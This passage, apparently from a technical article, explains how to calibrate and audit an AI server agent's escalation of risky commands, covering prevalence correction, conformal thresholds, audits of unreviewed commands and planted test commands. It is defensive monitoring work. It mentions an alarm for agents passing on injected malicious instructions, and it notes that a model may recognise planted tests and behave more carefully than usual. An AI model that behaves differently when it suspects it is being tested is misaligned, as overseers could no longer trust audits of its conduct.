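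The correction is much less useful when risk is rare. At 1% prevalence, an estimate from 10,000 commands could fall anywhere between 0% and about 2%. If the true false-alarm rate is 17% instead of 16%, the estimate rises by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the prevalence itself. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a result that remained uncertain after correction. The correction reduced an apparent difference between two experimental conditions from 11 points to 3, but the corrected interval included zero, and a separate rater put the difference at 7 points.

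Expectation-maximisation estimates prevalence from the reports rather than from a count of flags. It corrects every report using a first guess at the prevalence, takes the average corrected report as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stabilises. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before their probabilities are used to estimate prevalence.

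Both methods can go badly wrong if the commands themselves change. Suppose the company adopts a new storage system, and routine clean-up commands start to look one standard deviation more alarming to the agent. Its false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 50%, while prevalence stays at 1%. The formula counts all the extra flags as extra risk, so it gives a prevalence estimate of about 50%. Code that used this estimate to set the cut-off would lower it from 0.5 to 0.01 and escalate nearly everything.

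Reviewers can catch this mistake quickly. About 84% of the escalations would be warranted if half of all commands had really become risky, but fewer than 2% would be if only the harmless commands had changed. Reviewing a few dozen escalations is enough to tell which happened, so a developer should do that before letting an estimated prevalence change the cut-off.

### When the cases change

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tests an alarm that compares an AI agent's email with the records the agent has read, to catch it passing on malicious instructions. Xiao set the threshold for each of two models using 192 harmless replies, none of which triggered the alarm. Xiao then changed the wording of the requests and the format of the records but kept the same four kinds of task in equal shares. The alarm flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%)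 from the other.

Sample size can't explain this, because zero alerts in 192 cases is compatible with a true rate of at most about 1.6%. Correcting for prevalence wouldn't have helped either, since every reply was harmless both times. The stricter threshold also made the alarm nearly useless. After calibration, it caught one of the 19 replies that spread an instruction, down from 11 at its default setting.

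Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on errors, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or that probabilities are accurate. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) applied one to mathematics problems. Their system samples 16 solutions, gives more weight to those that look better, and answers only if the winning answer's share of the weighted vote exceeds a threshold. To keep wrong answers below 10% of all problems, they choose the lowest threshold that gives no more than 19 wrong answers on 200 labelled problems. The guarantee holds on average if new problems come from the same source as the labelled ones.

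They also set thresholds on an easier collection of problems and tried them on a harder one, then set new thresholds using 25 labelled problems from the harder collection. The target was 10% in every case.

| Model | Wrong answers, old threshold | Wrong answers, new threshold | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 41% | 6% | 99% → 19% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 26% | 8% | 86% → 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7% | 5% | 70% → 62% |

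The old threshold still worked for Qwen3-1.7B, which was about equally accurate on both collections. The other two models were much less accurate on the harder collection, and the new thresholds limited their errors mostly by making them refuse to answer. A recalibrated agent might similarly escalate most of its work until its sensitivity improves.

The minimum number of labelled cases is one divided by the target, minus one. A 10% target needs at least nine cases and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. Labelling errors also limit how strict the target can be. With a stronger model and a 2% target, the system declined every problem in most trials, because all 16 solutions sometimes agreed on an answer the grader rejected. At least 24 of the 35 rejected answers were correct, such as −1/4 where the answer key had −0.25.

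### Rules that meet the target and miss the risky cases

Gu and colleagues cap errors as a share of all cases, which does almost nothing to prevent misses when risky cases are rare. If 1% of commands are risky, an agent that never escalates makes errors on only 1% of commands, well below a 10% cap.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reports a less extreme version of this problem in medicine. A model predicted which lung cancer patients would die within two years, and a conformal rule either cleared each patient or sent them to a doctor for review. Deaths were less common than in the model's training data, so Li and colleagues corrected the scores by adding a constant to the log odds, the same kind of correction as in the formula above.

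Before the correction, the rule sent every patient to review. Afterwards it sent only 42.5%, and its overall coverage, the usual measure of whether a conformal rule works, stayed at 91%, above the 90% target. But it cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. About 15% of the cleared patients died, compared with 23% of the whole group, so the rule barely separated patients who died from those who survived. These figures are averages over repeated random splits of just 123 patients, 28 of whom died, and they varied widely. With or without the correction, a second model cleared about 41% of the patients who died, so the correction isn't always the cause.

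Li and colleagues then set a separate threshold using only the patients who died. The rule now cleared fewer than 2% of patients who died, but it sent 96% of all patients to review because the calibration set had too few deaths. A 10% limit on missed deaths requires at least nine deaths in that set, and it had about seven on average. With fewer than nine, the method clears almost nobody.

For the server agent, limiting misses to 10% of risky commands would also require at least nine labelled risky commands. At 1% prevalence, a developer would have to label about 1,300 random commands to have a 90% chance of finding nine. Limiting misses to 1% would require 99 risky commands, which means labelling roughly 10,000 commands. Li and colleagues also recommend using separate cases for each of three steps: correcting for prevalence, setting the threshold and checking the result. Reusing labels can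 make the result look better than it is.

### Guarantees that survive change

Some methods drop the assumption that new cases resemble old ones, but they give a weaker guarantee or need more feedback. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, compare 13 earlier methods, only six of which work without that assumption. Two of the six control only the long-run average, which allows a bad week as long as later weeks make up for it. Another two give guarantees that hold at any single moment chosen in advance, but not at all moments together. The guarantees of the last two hold at every moment, but they limit errors among all answers, not among the released ones.

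Khosravi and Huo designed a method for a model that keeps training while in use, such as a hospital's question-answering system with a 5% limit on faulty answers. It gives each candidate threshold a running score that starts at 1. The score rises slightly when an answer that the threshold would release passes an automatic check, and drops sharply when one fails. With a 5% limit and a moderate setting, a pass multiplies the score by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525, so one failure cancels about 26 passes. A threshold becomes available once its score reaches a level that an unsafe threshold would be very unlikely to reach. The system uses the most permissive available threshold and releases nothing if none is available.

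With high probability, the error rate among released answers never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. In tests that included 10,300 rounds with models still in training, the method was the only one of ten that kept its guarantee in every test while still releasing answers. The guarantee depends on confident answers being safer than doubtful ones and on the error rate changing only slowly.

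It also depends on an automatic check of every answer. A hospital can check a dosage against a rule, but the company has no program to check whether the server agent's commands were risky. If it did, it could use that program to block risky commands directly. When an agent flags risk, only people can judge whether its commands were risky, and they can review only a sample.

### Auditing the actions nobody reviewed

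An engineer judges every command the agent escalates, so those commands are already labeled. The agent's misses are all among the commands it ran without asking. To find them, the company has to have a reviewer check a random sample of those commands. The reviewer should judge each command by what the agent could have known at the time, not by whether damage followed.

If an audit of n commands finds no risky ones, the true share of risky commands is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An audit that finds none in 300 commands therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 commands. If the audit finds one risky command, a limit of 0.1% requires about 4,700 commands, and if it finds two, about 6,300. If the auditor recognises only half of the risky commands, each audit must be twice as large to give the same limit.

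A clean audit isn't always the right goal, because an agent that is working properly can still run some risky commands. At 1% prevalence, if an agent has a d' of 2, the right criterion and a 1% threshold, about 0.19% of the commands it doesn't escalate will be risky. An audit of 3,000 of these commands should find about six risky ones. The auditor can predict this number from the average corrected report on the unescalated commands and compare it with the actual count. If the agent is working properly, only about one audit in 70 would find 12 or more.

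Auditors can find misses faster by concentrating on commands just below the cut-off. For this agent, 86% of the misses have reports between 0.12 and 0.5, but only 41% of the unescalated commands do. Auditors should still check some commands with very low reports, because a kind of risk that the agent doesn't recognise at all would show up there. If they sample some reports more heavily than others, they must weight the results accordingly when estimating the overall miss rate.

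### Planting risky commands

Since natural risky commands are rare, a developer can also plant some, as airports do when they show screeners fake images of weapons. About 200 planted commands are enough to estimate a hit rate of 84% to within five percentage points. At 1% prevalence, the developer would have to label about 20,000 commands to find 200 natural risky ones. The developer can measure the false-alarm rate in the same way, by planting harmless commands that resemble risky ones.

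A planted command can do real damage if the agent runs it. The test therefore needs a disposable copy of the system, or a barrier outside the agent that stops the command after the agent has decided to run it. The barrier must reliably recognise planted commands by marks that the agent cannot see.

A language model may also recognise an artificial case and behave more carefully than usual. Copying real incidents, including their ordinary clutter of tickets and file names, makes this less likely. But planted cases test only for the kinds of risk their author thought of. Searchers who got planted examples of one target became no better at finding another. Similarly, an agent that catches every planted deletion may still miss a dangerous change to access rights.

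If the agent keeps learning from its work, planted cases also raise the share of risky commands in its training data, which lowers its criterion. The developer should exclude these cases from training and from any estimate of prevalence. Planted cases also add to reviewers' fatigue, and an engineer who has seen many drills may mistake a real emergency for a drill. The system can avoid both problems by recording the escalation of a planted command without sending it to a person, unless the drill is meant to test the reviewer too.

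### When to recalibrate

If only the prevalence changes, updating one number in the correction formula is enough. A change in what the commands look like, or in how well the agent reads them, requires new labelled cases. The table lists signs that can help distinguish these changes.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More flags, and a larger share of them warranted | Risky commands have become commoner | Update the prevalence |
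| More flags, and a smaller share of them warranted | Harmless commands look more alarming | Label new cases and recalibrate |
| Steady flags, but audits find more misses than predicted | A new kind of risk, or reports that are too low | Label the misses, then recalibrate or retrain |
| Planted commands caught less often at the same cut-off | The agent reads risk less well | Check recent changes to the model and its tools |

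The developer shouldn't wait for these signs after changing the model. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training Llama-3.1-8B for accuracy improved its answers but often made its own confidence signals worse at identifying errors. The probe stayed much more reliable because they refitted it to the trained model. A new tool or kind of customer can also make old calibration cases unrepresentative, even if the model is the same.

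A rare risk can become common before an audit detects the change. If risky commands rise from 0.19% to 1% of those the agent runs, an audit of 100 commands a day finds about one a day instead of one every five days, and the company may need a week or more to be sure the rate has changed. Until the new labels arrive, the company can lower the cut-off for irreversible commands, where a miss does the most harm, and leave it unchanged for the rest.
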